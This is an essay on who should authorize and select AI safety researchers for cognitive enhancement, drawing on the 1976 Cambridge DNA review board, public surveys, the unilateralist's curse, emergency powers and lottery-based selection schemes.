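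Suppose a panel of experts estimated a 2 percent chance that an enhanced researcher would use her abilities to seize power. An outsider might have to accept that estimate for lack of a better one. But someone who thinks extinction is otherwise likely might find a 2 percent risk tolerable, while someone who expects AI to turn out fine might find it outrageous. A more accurate estimate would not settle their disagreement.

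### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

A public mandate would be less valuable if ordinary people could not follow the subject. A dispute over recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this in 1976, the year after Asilomar. Harvard was planning a laboratory at P3, the second strictest of four containment levels, and the city council held two hearings before overflow crowds. At the second, on July 7, it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed the two strictest levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). It also asked for a board to study the danger. The council later extended the moratorium, which may be why some accounts say it lasted six months.

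The city manager, James Sullivan, had to find the members. He explained in a letter to the council on August 6 (Sullivan, 1976) that he had rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would compete for the neutrals. He had also rejected a panel of scientists, because the disagreement about the hazards was among scientists and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds.

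Accounts differ on how many people he appointed. An anniversary article in Cambridge Day gives seven members, and Dalton's January 1977 *Harvard Crimson* report, *DNA, Eventually*, gives eight. Sullivan's letter settles the question by naming nine people. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) explains that the original chairman, who ran the city's health department, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which left eight voting members, four women and four men. The figure of seven seems to be a mistake.

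Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* reports that Sullivan called the panel's members "laymen." None did research in biology, but they weren't a cross-section of the city. They included a specialist in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer and two former city councillors, one of whom had also been mayor. Another member was Sheldon Krimsky, who taught at Tufts University and later criticized Asilomar's narrow guest list.

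The board met for more than four months and ran itself like a jury. It heard 75 hours of testimony from federal officials, leading scientists, laboratory technicians and activists. It could also hire consultants, ask to see laboratory designs and request reports from the biosafety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra precautions. Experiments in P3 laboratories would have to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survived outside the lab. The universities would strengthen their safety committees and watch for escaped organisms, and the city would set up a biohazards committee. The board also urged the federal government to extend its guidelines to industry, since Senators Javits and Kennedy had complained that industry wasn't covered.

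Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the rule about weakened bacteria was stricter than necessary. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who had taken over as chairman, explained that some experiments then done at the strictest level might later move down to P3, and that the rule would add caution "at not much trouble to the researcher." The board had taken the idea for the rule from a University of Michigan study. To do its job well, the board only had to choose among measures that experts had proposed and give a sensible reason for its choice.

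The council adopted the recommendations in February. Dalton recounts in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Mayor Alfred Vellucci first sought a complete ban on the research. When that failed, he joined the other eight councillors in a unanimous vote but filed an affidavit recording his strong opposition. Park and Thacher say a permanent ban lost by 6–5, which is hard to reconcile with a council of nine. Councillor Barbara Ackerman, who had guided the recommendations through, argued that the city couldn't stop the research. If scientists couldn't work in their laboratories, she said, they would do it "in their basements in Belmont," a neighboring town.

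Scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said it had educated itself successfully and shown sober judgment, and Meselson was also impressed. Their praise is better evidence of the board's competence than the lack of any known outbreak since, because the danger was probably slight from the start. Lay oversight also didn't drive the research away. According to Cambridge Day, 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city, and the committee the council created still operates under a slightly different name.

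The Cambridge board showed that lay people can understand a technical dispute well enough to set conditions on dangerous work. But its members had an easier task than an enhancement panel would. They had to judge whether bacteria might escape from a building and make their neighbors ill, and laboratories could test whether a strain survived outside. Nobody could similarly test how a person more intelligent than anyone alive would behave. The board also wrote rules for any scientist who used a P3 laboratory and never had to choose which scientists deserved to use one.

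### Juries and surveys since then

In 2022, a British citizens' jury of 21 people with personal experience of genetic conditions considered whether the government should ever think about changing the law to allow the editing of embryos for serious disease. Most said that it should. Because the jurors were informed and had a stake in the treatment, their answer does not measure the views of the general public. They were also not asked about raising intelligence.

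*Global citizen deliberation on genome editing* (Dryzek, Nicol, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2020) proposed an assembly of at least 100 ordinary citizens from around the world. It would come closer than any national jury to giving everyone affected a voice. However, it would deliberate about genome editing in general and have no power to license anything or choose recipients.

Surveys reach more people but give them less time to think. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, has asked about enhancement several times:

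- In 2016 it asked 4,726 American adults about brain chips that would greatly improve a healthy person's mental abilities. Sixty-nine percent were worried about them, and 66 percent would not want one. Seventy-three percent expected the chips to increase inequality because only the wealthy would have them at first.
- In 2018 it asked 2,537 American adults about changing a baby's genes. Seventy-two percent thought this was appropriate for treating a serious disease the baby would have at birth, but only 19 percent thought so if the purpose was to make the baby more intelligent.
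- In 2021 it asked 10,260 American adults whether widespread use of brain chips for faster and more accurate thinking would be good for society. Thirteen percent said yes, 56 percent said it would be bad, and the rest were unsure.

Neither these surveys nor the British jury covered safety researchers. Someone who doesn't want a brain chip might be happy for ten volunteers to have one if it would prevent a catastrophe. Someone else might tolerate chips that anyone could buy but object strongly to a small group keeping them to itself. Still, the surveys are evidence against any panel's claim to have the public's silent support, because most Americans who had an opinion opposed enhancing intelligence, and worry about who would have it first was already widespread.

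### Doubts about citizens' panels

Whoever organizes a panel can influence its conclusions. Science for the People, the activist group that had criticized Asilomar, complained that Harvard's representatives arranged the speakers on both sides at the Cambridge council's hearings. Sullivan then chose the board's members and limited them to questions of public health. In its final report, the board said that the controversy raised philosophical issues beyond its assignment, and that scientists should not impose risks "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks." A panel asked which safety researchers should go first would be similarly restricted, because the question assumes that somebody should.

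Small panels also miss minority opinions. If one person in ten holds a view, a randomly chosen group of eight has about a 43 percent chance of including nobody who holds it. With 21 people the chance falls to about 11 percent, and with 100 it is close to zero. Cambridge didn't choose its board at random, so the board might have missed more than these figures suggest. But its members lived in the city where any accident would happen. A panel from one city or country could not represent everyone enhanced researchers might endanger.

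Experts may dominate the hearings even when they have no vote. The scientists who favored the Cambridge research presented the more polished case, according to Cambridge Day. Park and Thacher, who wanted popular control of science and thought the board had been too moderate, credit much of the board's independence to scientists and technicians who were willing to contradict Harvard. They doubted that other cities could count on such conditions, and thought that even randomly chosen members might defer too much to experts. Qualified dissenters could be harder to find for enhancement, because the people who know most about using it for AI safety are mostly its advocates. If a panel met again after the first researchers had been enhanced, those researchers might be the most persuasive witnesses it had heard.

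A committee of safety researchers would have most of these faults. It would frame its own question, it would be small, and its senior members would probably dominate the rest. One advantage of a citizens' panel is that its members need not be candidates for enhancement or friends of candidates. A consultation also need not make the whole decision. Britain held one on mitochondrial donation, and Parliament voted afterwards.

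### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Experiments could address some of the disagreement. Several organizers with different views of AI could put the same question about enhancement to separate, randomly chosen panels. If the panels reached similar conclusions, the worry about framing would be less serious. Organizers could also compare how well panels and specialists judge an old scientific dispute whose answer is now known but which the panel members had never heard of. One expert's testimony would contain a hidden flaw.

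Safety researchers could also test their own claim. A committee of them could publish predictions about which junior colleagues would drop a failing idea, or which alignment proposals would turn out to have fatal flaws. If it clearly did better than informed outsiders over several years, people would have the kind of evidence Raz thinks they need before deferring to it. That evidence would apply to the committee's judgment of research and would be of little help in deciding how much risk the rest of the world should accept.

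Testing Estlund's objection would require asking people in many countries, after they had heard both sides, whether they would let a panel of safety researchers make the choice. If nearly everyone agreed, including those who doubted that AI was dangerous, the panel's expertise would be generally acceptable and his objection would lose most of its force. If many reasonable people still refused, the panel would have no authority over them, even if all its predictions had been correct.

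## Whether urgency excuses acting without a public mandate

Supporters of enhancement could accept that expertise gives nobody the right to choose for everyone else, but argue that there is no time to ask the public. A citizens' panel takes months and a treaty takes years, and if superhuman AI arrives first and kills everyone, the consultation will have been useless. RaDVaC's founders used similar reasoning when they took their own vaccine without waiting for trials, but nobody seems to have published a full defense of applying it to the enhancement of safety researchers.

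### The argument from necessity

The argument would run roughly as follows:

- An AI catastrophe may be only a few years away.
- Enhancing some safety researchers might prevent it.
- Getting public authorization would take longer than the time left.
- People who can prevent a catastrophe may act without permission if they have no time to get it, provided they answer for what they did.
- A small group may therefore enhance the first researchers now and seek approval afterwards.

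If enhancement might help, the argument depends on how much time is left and how a lack of time affects who has the authority to approve it.

Urgency changes what people may do. Many courts would excuse a hiker who broke into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard, though he might have to pay for the window. He couldn't reach the owner, who would probably have agreed anyway, and he did little damage. A group that enhanced researchers without a public mandate would impose a much larger risk on people it could have asked, many of whom would have refused.

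Courts have been stricter when someone saves lives by endangering others. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), English judges convicted two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy to stay alive. The court objected, among other things, that the people who benefit from such a necessity would also judge whether it existed. The same objection would apply to a group of safety researchers that declared the emergency, chose the remedy and received the enhancement.

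The argument also has to establish authority, which an excuse can't do. An excuse reduces the blame for a single act, whereas authority gives other people a reason to accept a decision. The hiker may escape punishment, but he doesn't gain the right to decide who uses the cabin next winter. A group that enhanced ten people would have chosen who keeps unusual power long after the emergency ends.

The promise to answer to the public later is weak too. Fredrickson recounts that Robert Pollack, who telephoned Paul Berg in 1971 to object to his virus experiment, reportedly complained that scientists should not do the first, messiest experiments in secret and then announce them at a press conference. By then the public can criticize the experiment but can't prevent it. With enhancement, critics might also have to argue with researchers who have become much more intelligent than they are.

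### How much time MIRI's plan needs

MIRI comes close to the necessity argument when it says that people must weigh the ethical problems of enhancement against letting superintelligence kill everyone. But it doesn't ask anyone to skip getting permission, and it denies that modest enhancement is a drastic measure. MIRI also warns on If Anyone Builds It that enhancement could not save anyone from an AI breakthrough in the next few years. It thinks even people well beyond Einstein's level probably couldn't design a safe superintelligence during an arms race, and that they would need a halt to frontier AI and then years or decades to work.

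*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* and the discussion around it also put worldwide coordination first and enhancement or uploading afterwards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, estimates that learning how to resume AI development safely after a halt could take decades of dedicated research. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a treaty designed to last that long. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the computation used to train new AIs, and no unmonitored facility could hold more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

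If governments imposed such a halt, there would be time to seek a mandate for enhancement. Countries that could agree to monitor one another's data centers would also have officials and meetings for discussing enhancement. Without a halt, MIRI itself thinks enhancement would come too late, so a secret program would deprive everyone else of a say without achieving its purpose.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes four possible futures, and the halt is only one of them. In the others, the United States races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide, governments leave companies mostly alone, or countries sabotage one another's projects. A group that claimed it had to act without a public mandate in one of these other futures would be departing from MIRI's plan, and would have to explain why enhancement could still work in time.

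A supporter could reply that a halt might not last. If it seemed likely to collapse after 15 years, four years of consultation would take up more than a quarter of that time. This is a good reason to begin early, but research and consultation can happen at the same time. Testing electrodes in animals or gene editors in cells doesn't enhance anyone's mind, so scientists can do it while the public decides whether anyone should be enhanced.

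### Forecasts two decades apart

Supporters who don't expect a halt need a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive, and the available forecasts differ widely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term to mean roughly that a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

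The forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, best known for its scenario *AI 2027*. They were influenced most by an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. They published quickly and warn of possible modeling errors, though they doubt these would change their main conclusions.

A 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts gave a much later date. Their combined answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047, that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming scientific research continued undisrupted. This is a demanding version of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that covers physical work as well as office work, which explains part of the gap between the two forecasts.

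Recent experience favors the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) had underestimated progress most. Experts had also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The AI Impacts survey is also about three years older than METR's estimate.

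But the AI Futures Project's own dates have moved a great deal in one year:

- In February 2026 the authors of *AI 2027* judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they expected. They moved AGI back to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).
- In April Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, went the other way. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers came forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.
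- In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter.
- In November came the forecast for 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given a chance below 4 percent to AI speeding up progress as much as they now think it has.

Revising a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible, but a group that enhanced someone in November because of the latest forecast could not undo the enhancement in February if the forecast changed again.

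Which routes could produce enhanced researchers in time also depends on the forecast. If AI can replace the best researchers in 2027, none will, and an emergency can't justify breaking rules for a remedy that will arrive too late. Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

If AGI arrives in the late 2040s, brain implants, gene editing in adults and perhaps emulation could all matter, and governments would have two decades to decide about them. The embryo route would leave less time, because a child who needed 15 to 20 years to grow up would have to be conceived between 2027 and 2032 to be ready by 2047. A long consultation could use up that time. But even with immediate permission, researchers would not yet know how to produce such a child safely.

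The necessity argument is therefore most plausible for dates in between. Suppose surgeons had a promising implant in 2033 and most forecasters expected superhuman AI in 2035. Authorization would come too late if it took two years, but might not if it took six months.

### How long authorization has taken

The following cases show how long public bodies have needed to authorize disputed or urgent biomedical work. In two of them, an intermediate decision allowed some work to go ahead or settled the main political question.

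| Case | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, United States | Request for emergency authorization, November 20, 2020 | FDA authorization, December 11, 2020 | 3 weeks |
| Cambridge Experimentation Review Board | City council votes for a moratorium and a board, July 7, 1976 | Council adopts the board's recommendations, February 1977 | 7 months |
| Recombinant DNA, interim rules | Scientists call for a moratorium, July 18, 1974 | NIH committee adopts the Asilomar terms, February 28, 1975 | 7 months |
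| Recombinant DNA, full guidelines | Same call, July 18, 1974 | NIH releases its guidelines, June 1976 | 23 months |
| UK mitochondrial donation, change in the law | Regulator's first expert review, early 2011 | Parliament approves the regulations, February 2015 | 4 years |
| UK mitochondrial donation, first clinic | Same review, early 2011 | Newcastle clinic receives its licence, March 2017 | 6 years |

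The vaccine was authorized so quickly partly because much of the work was done before the count began. By November 2020, the companies had results from a trial of about 44,000 people, and Congress had written the emergency procedure years earlier. The Cambridge board's decision covered only laboratories in one city. Britain's process took six years and included public consultation and a new law, so it is the closest guide to what a democracy would need for enhancement.

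None of these bodies had to compare candidates for a scarce privilege or consult people in other countries. A national decision about enhancing safety researchers would probably take several years, and an international one could take longer. That is a small part of the decades MIRI has in mind, but it would be too long if superhuman AI were two years away. In that case, requiring the full process would amount to refusing permission, and officials who required it should admit this.

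People can also lose patience with a much shorter delay. At Asilomar, James Watson called for an end to the moratorium he had helped start only seven months earlier. According to Fredrickson, Maxine Singer immediately stood up and asked what had changed.

### Why the most optimistic group decides

Even if time is short, the group most willing to act alone may be a poor judge of whether anyone should. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a situation in which any one of several groups can carry out a project that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for the world, and each goes ahead if it estimates that the project's value is positive. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. If the project is harmful, it will still go ahead if even one group mistakenly judges it beneficial, however many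 others hold back.

Let *p* be the chance that one group wrongly judges a harmful project to be good, and let *N* be the number of groups. If the groups make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten groups and a 10 percent chance of error for each, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 percent.

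This holds even if the groups are unselfish and have no general tendency to overestimate. Groups that also hoped to profit from an enhancement or get ahead of a rival would presumably have a higher than 10 percent chance of error.

Urgency makes the problem worse because groups in a hurry have less time to compare evidence, and those that fear interference may not reveal that they are considering the project. If groups followed the necessity argument, the first to act would also tend to be the one that expected dangerous AI soonest. It could be too optimistic about enhancement and too pessimistic about the time left.

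Bostrom et al. give a historical example of a decision made under this kind of pressure. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium might make an enormously powerful explosion. He resolved to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. According to Bostrom et al., he started Britain's atomic bomb project when he confided in colleagues. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, which continued without him.

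### What shared evidence changes

The 65 percent figure depends on the ten groups making independent mistakes. If they all relied on the same evidence and reasoned identically, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance that anyone acted would fall to 10 percent. If they formed two independent camps and everyone within a camp thought alike, the chance would be 19 percent. Safety researchers read many of the same papers and often know one another, so a realistic figure is probably well below 65 percent.

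A vote is less likely to catch a mistake that the voters share. Suppose each of the ten groups had a 10 percent chance of wrongly favoring a harmful project, and they agreed to act only if at least six voted in favor. If their errors were independent, the chance of approving the project would be about one in 7,000. If they all made the same error, the chance would still be 10 percent, because the vote would be unanimous. Safety researchers who share a mistaken premise about AI would therefore gain little by consulting only one another.

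Pooling information can make each group less likely to be wrong. One group may know of an animal that had seizures months after surgery, and another may have an honest estimate of how soon a rival will finish. Groups that share such facts might still disagree afterwards.

### Whether careful people escape the problem

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the result applies only to people who act naively on their own impressions. In its example, several scientists are deciding whether to publish a risky paper. One scientist's decision matters only if all the others stay silent. If the others would publish whenever they thought it was a good idea, their silence means they all think it is a bad one, so the lone optimist should suspect a mistake.

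The reasoning then becomes circular, because if all the scientists worked this out and stayed silent whatever they thought, the optimist could learn nothing from their silence and could go back to trusting her own judgment. The solution is for each scientist who favors publication to publish only some of the time. With 15 scientists who are each right 75 percent of the time, and who want to publish only if it is more likely to do good than harm, each one who favors publication would publish about 15 percent of the time.

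On those figures, naive scientists would publish a harmful paper almost 99 percent of the time, and scientists who think hard about their own fallibility would do so about 43 percent of the time. If the scientists decided by simple majority vote, the figure would fall to about 2 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend several ways of holding back, including sharing evidence, following existing laws and taking a vote. They cite the 1974 moratorium, when scientists agreed to wait for a joint decision. A group can hold back and keep its opinion, as long as it gives up its claim to act on that opinion alone. They also point out that following national laws can recreate the problem between countries, because the most optimistic government may allow what the others forbid.

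A vote among those able to act may include the wrong people. It would leave out everyone else the project affects, as well as people who could have developed the technology but chose not to because they thought it harmful. For enhancement, a vote among the companies and laboratories with a working method would consist mostly of people who had already decided that enhancement was a good idea.

### When acting alone might be right

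Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks existing institutions often make the curse manageable. A chemist who finds a promising molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests will catch the dangers. The same is true of early enhancement research. Armstrong thinks extra caution matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated fields and small risks of extreme harm. The first enhanced safety researchers would raise all three concerns.

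*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* raises another objection, based on an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that past experience doesn't clearly support their advice. Dissidents and eccentrics began much of what people now call progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it.

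Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were perhaps too hostile to independent thought. Ellsberg's example supports informing the public more than it supports a secret enhancement program, since he gave citizens information they could use to judge their government. The historical record also could not include a unilateral act that killed everyone.

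The curse also works in reverse. If each of ten countries could veto a beneficial program and had a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one would block it is again about 65 percent. Supporters of enhancement would therefore be right to reject a rule requiring every government to agree. This is a reason to prefer some kind of majority vote, but it doesn't give a small group the right to proceed alone.

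### Emergency powers

Emergency authorization gives governments an option between a long consultation and a private decision. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the US health secretary can declare that circumstances justify the emergency use of certain medical products. The FDA may then authorize a product if it may be effective against a serious or life-threatening condition, its likely benefits outweigh its risks, and there is no adequate approved alternative. The FDA must publish its reasons and can revise or revoke the authorization, which otherwise ends when the declaration does.

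International law sets similar limits on governments. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets them suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. They must tell the other parties to the treaty what they have suspended and why. They may never suspend the ban on medical or scientific experiments without free consent, so even a genuine AI emergency would not entitle a government to enhance researchers against their will.

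A legislature could write a comparable law for enhancement. It might allow a health minister to approve up to ten volunteers for one year, but require her to publish the evidence that AI was an imminent danger and require a court or committee to review her decision within months. This would be much better than letting a group of colleagues declare its own emergency, because the minister would have to justify her decision to people who could dismiss her.

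A time limit ends the permission but not its effects. If doctors edited researchers' brain cells during a one-year emergency, the researchers would still have the edits in the second year, along with whatever they had learned or built. A later review could lead to penalties for the minister who gave permission and prevent further operations, but it could not give the public back the chance to refuse the earlier ones.

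Vaccination can't be undone either, but health officials can stop giving a vaccine that turns out to be dangerous, which protects people who haven't yet had it. In April 2021 American officials paused the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine for ten days to investigate rare blood clots. With enhancement, the first ten recipients might be the only ones, and much of the danger would be to people who never received the treatment.

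Reviewers would also struggle to tell whether the emergency had been real. If no catastrophe followed, the enhanced researchers could claim to have prevented it, and critics could reply that it was never coming. Officials might renew the emergency powers indefinitely, because the danger from AI has no obvious end. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979 that was still in force more than forty years later.

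Emergency powers would suit a removable implant better than a permanent genetic edit. A minister could license the implant for a year and set aside money to remove it, though a recipient might refuse the second operation. Emergency powers would hardly suit embryo edits, because any emergency that justified them would have to last until the children grew up.

Legislators could also make a quick decision possible by agreeing in advance on who may declare an emergency, what evidence they need and how many people they may approve. Supporters who expect a crisis could ask for such a law today without delaying enhancement, because no method is ready to use.

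## Whether dividing the decision removes the conflict of interest

Even if legislators prepared for an emergency, someone would still have to pick the recipients, and the people who know most about safety research might want to be chosen themselves. If those experts wrote the criteria, they could write ones they would meet. A recipient would gain ability and probably status, and might gain a great deal of power over how people build superhuman AI.

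Forbidding committee members to choose themselves would stop only the most obvious abuse. A member could still favor a former student, or a friend who would choose her in the next round. The usual remedy is to separate those who advise, those who choose and those who benefit. Separate bodies could be responsible for permitting the procedure, choosing the recipients, setting their conditions and stopping the program.

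### The genome project's rule about its own staff

The Human Genome Project, which set out to sequence the whole human genome, had to decide whose DNA to use. In the summer of 1996, just before large-scale sequencing began, researchers noticed that nearly all their material came from three men and one woman. The National Research Council's *Handling Genetic Data in the Laboratory* (1998) reports that the identities of at least two were known because they worked at laboratories supplying the DNA. Apparently nobody had told at least two of the four that their sequences would become public, and one of those two had since died.

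That August, the heads of the two federal genome programs, Francis Collins and Aristides Patrinos, approved the U.S. Department of Energy's *NCHGR-DOE Guidance on Human Subjects Issues in Large-Scale DNA Sequencing*. The guidance recommended that laboratories not recruit donors from their own staff, including the scientist in charge, because staff might feel pressure to donate, their identities would be more likely to leak, and the public might think the choice "elitist."

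Collins and Patrinos also divided the work. A genetics unit would recruit the donors, obtain their consent and pass on samples without names. The laboratory preparing the DNA would never meet the donors. Collins and Patrinos suggested taking samples from five to ten volunteers and picking one at random, so that even the donors couldn't be sure whose DNA the project had used. Both an ethics board and the funding agency had to approve the arrangements before recruitment began.

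Pieter de Jong, a researcher in Buffalo, New York, advertised in newspapers and on the radio, and 500 or 600 people were willing to donate. He took the first ten men and ten women whom genetic counselors approved and paid them in cash to avoid a paper trail. His laboratory replaced the numbers on the samples and kept no record of the change. One man and one woman were then chosen at random.

This worked well partly because it hardly mattered who the donors were. Any two people share about 99.9 percent of their DNA, so the project lost nothing scientifically by excluding its own experts. Donors also got no medical benefit and, in Buffalo, only a small payment. The rule was mainly meant to protect staff from pressure and exposure, and only the worry about elitism resembles the problem with enhancement. Feygin and colleagues adopted the rule for uploading, where excluding insiders would be a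 much greater loss because the donor's abilities and character matter. The rule is also more necessary there, because insiders would have something to gain.

The rule was also limited to publicly funded work. Celera, a private company, was sequencing the genome in competition with the public project. Celera's former head, Craig Venter, revealed in 2002 that much of the DNA the company had sequenced was his own.

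### Experts who advise but do not decide

The FDA consults committees of outside experts about new drugs but makes the final decision itself. Federal law generally bars committee members from advising on a matter in which they have a financial interest, though the agency can grant a waiver if it needs someone's expertise enough. The people running an enhancement program would be tempted to grant many waivers, because few people know the subject. Rules about money would also miss much of the conflict, since a committee member who sold her shares in an implant company could still be influenced by a friendship or her commitment to a theory of alignment.

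Another weakness of dividing the decision is that those with final authority may not adopt an advisory panel's proposal. Kenya appointed an expert panel to propose which health services public funds should cover. The panel's manual set out how members should declare and manage conflicts of interest, and *A qualitative evaluation of priority-setting by the Health Benefits Package Advisory Panel* judged the manual a good safeguard for the panel's process. But senior politicians didn't adopt the proposal, so, as one participant explained, there was "nothing to appeal."

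A government could ask impartial experts for a list of researchers suitable for enhancement and then choose other people. To prevent this, the experts would need a limited power of their own. If the law required anyone receiving an enhancement to meet the experts' standard, a minister could still reject their candidates but could not substitute an unqualified friend.

### Daniels and Sabin's conditions

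A division of powers settles who decides, but each body also needs a fair way to decide. In 1997 the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed one, called "accountability for reasonableness," for health insurers, which must refuse to pay for some treatments.

Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, notes that reasonable people disagree about how to share scarce medical care. Some would give more priority to the sickest patients, for example, while others would help as many people as possible. Since they are unlikely to agree on principles, he wants a process that both sides can regard as fair. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions for such a process. Decision-makers must publish their grounds, rely on reasons that the people concerned can accept as relevant, and revise decisions when new evidence or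 arguments appear. Someone must also enforce these three requirements.

For enhancement, giving public reasons would mean publishing the criteria before anyone applied and explaining each choice afterwards. The authorizer could keep medical records private, but in a small field even a short explanation might identify the recipient, so applicants would have to accept some loss of privacy. A program that couldn't reveal why it had chosen its recipients would fail this condition, even if it had a good reason for secrecy.

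The relevance condition would be harder to satisfy. Health committees share the goal of meeting people's medical needs fairly, whereas the public has never agreed that enhanced researchers should help design superintelligence. An applicant's skill at finding flaws in alignment plans is relevant only to people who accept that goal. Experts can also weigh relevant reasons differently from everyone else. In Ontario, expert panels working to reduce treatment waiting times mostly used similar reasons, but the public took no part in the decisions. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* concludes that nobody could know whether the public would have identified or applied the reasons in the same way.

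Relevant reasons can also conceal favoritism. Badano (2017) argues in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism* that Daniels's condition lets in too many criteria without saying how to weigh them. His example is NICE, which advises Britain's health service on which treatments to cover. It starts from cost-effectiveness but may also consider other factors, such as severity, innovation and benefits at the end of life. Badano thinks that decision-makers must then fall back on intuition, which allows vested interests to influence them unnoticed. Similarly, a panel free to choose how to balance brilliance, kindness and good judgment could defend almost any ten names. It could reduce this danger by fixing the weights before it saw the applications.

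An appeal would have to come before the operation, because a permanent enhancement can't be undone if it was wrongly approved. An insurer that wrongly refuses a treatment, by contrast, can sometimes pay for it later. The right to appeal should also extend beyond rejected applicants, because the people with the most to fear may never have applied. They should be able to present evidence that a chosen candidate is dangerous, or that the program has departed from its stated purpose.

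Enforcement would require a body that could close the clinic or withhold the equipment until the authorizer complied. That body would also need enough outsiders to influence its decisions. Daniels mentions two committees on new medical technologies, one for heart disease and one for cancer. The single lay member on the heart disease committee was less effective than the three on the cancer committee.

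The conditions do not settle every dispute about fairness. *The ethical canary* notes that people can disagree about what a fair procedure requires, and that critics fault this one for disregarding some kinds of reasons, such as religious ones. Someone who believes that humans should not redesign their own minds might find her objection excluded as irrelevant.

### Ten places and two hundred applicants

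In a hypothetical case, two hundred safety researchers apply for ten places in an enhancement program. About fifty are strong candidates by any sensible standard, and fifteen of those fifty are close associates of the field's senior researchers.

Under the simplest scheme, nine senior safety researchers, who cannot apply for access themselves, choose all ten recipients. A fair panel might pick three or four of its members' associates, but a biased one could pick ten and defend every choice, because fifteen of those associates are strong candidates. Controlling the program would require winning over only five of the nine researchers.

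Under a divided scheme, a legislature permits ten enhancements and sets conditions on the recipients' work. Technical experts set a competence threshold, which fifty applicants pass. A public lottery then picks ten of them, and a separate agency monitors the recipients. Each qualified applicant has a one in five chance, so on average three associates of the senior researchers get places. The winners also owe their places to no one, which might make them more willing to disagree with the people who ran the program.

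The lottery prevents favoritism only among those who pass the test. If the experts designed a test that only twenty applicants passed, including all fifteen of their associates, a fair lottery would give the associates an average of 7.5 of the ten places. The legislature could make it harder for the experts to favor their associates in this way by setting the number who pass in advance and having outside markers assess the work without seeing names.

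A lottery also sacrifices some quality. If applicants' scores follow a normal curve, the top ten would average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the top fifty about 1.3. Choosing randomly from the fifty would lower the average score by about 0.8 standard deviations. But if the test's correlation with success at aligning a superintelligence were only 0.3, the expected loss in that ability would be about 0.24 standard deviations. Experts who object that a lottery wastes talent are assuming that their test can identify it, but nobody knows the real correlation because nobody has aligned a superintelligence.

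Character is a stronger reason not to rely entirely on chance. If two of the fifty people who passed secretly wanted power, the lottery would pick at least one of them about 36 percent of the time. An independent panel could interview all fifty before the draw and remove anyone it distrusted for stated reasons. The panel might miss a skilled liar. But a panel that can only remove people is less dangerous than one that can hand out places, because it can't guarantee a friend's selection, though it could improve the friend's odds by removing rivals.

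Every part of the divided scheme could still fail to be independent:

| Step | Who decides | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission and conditions | Legislature | Supporters of enhancement supply most of the expert advice and write a vague purpose into the law |
| Competence threshold | Technical experts | The experts test for the skills and opinions of their own circle |
| Choice of recipients | Independent panel, then a lottery | The panel removes a favorite's rivals, or one employer enters most of its staff |
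| Monitoring | Separate agency | The agency hires from the same small field, or its staff hope for a place in the next round |

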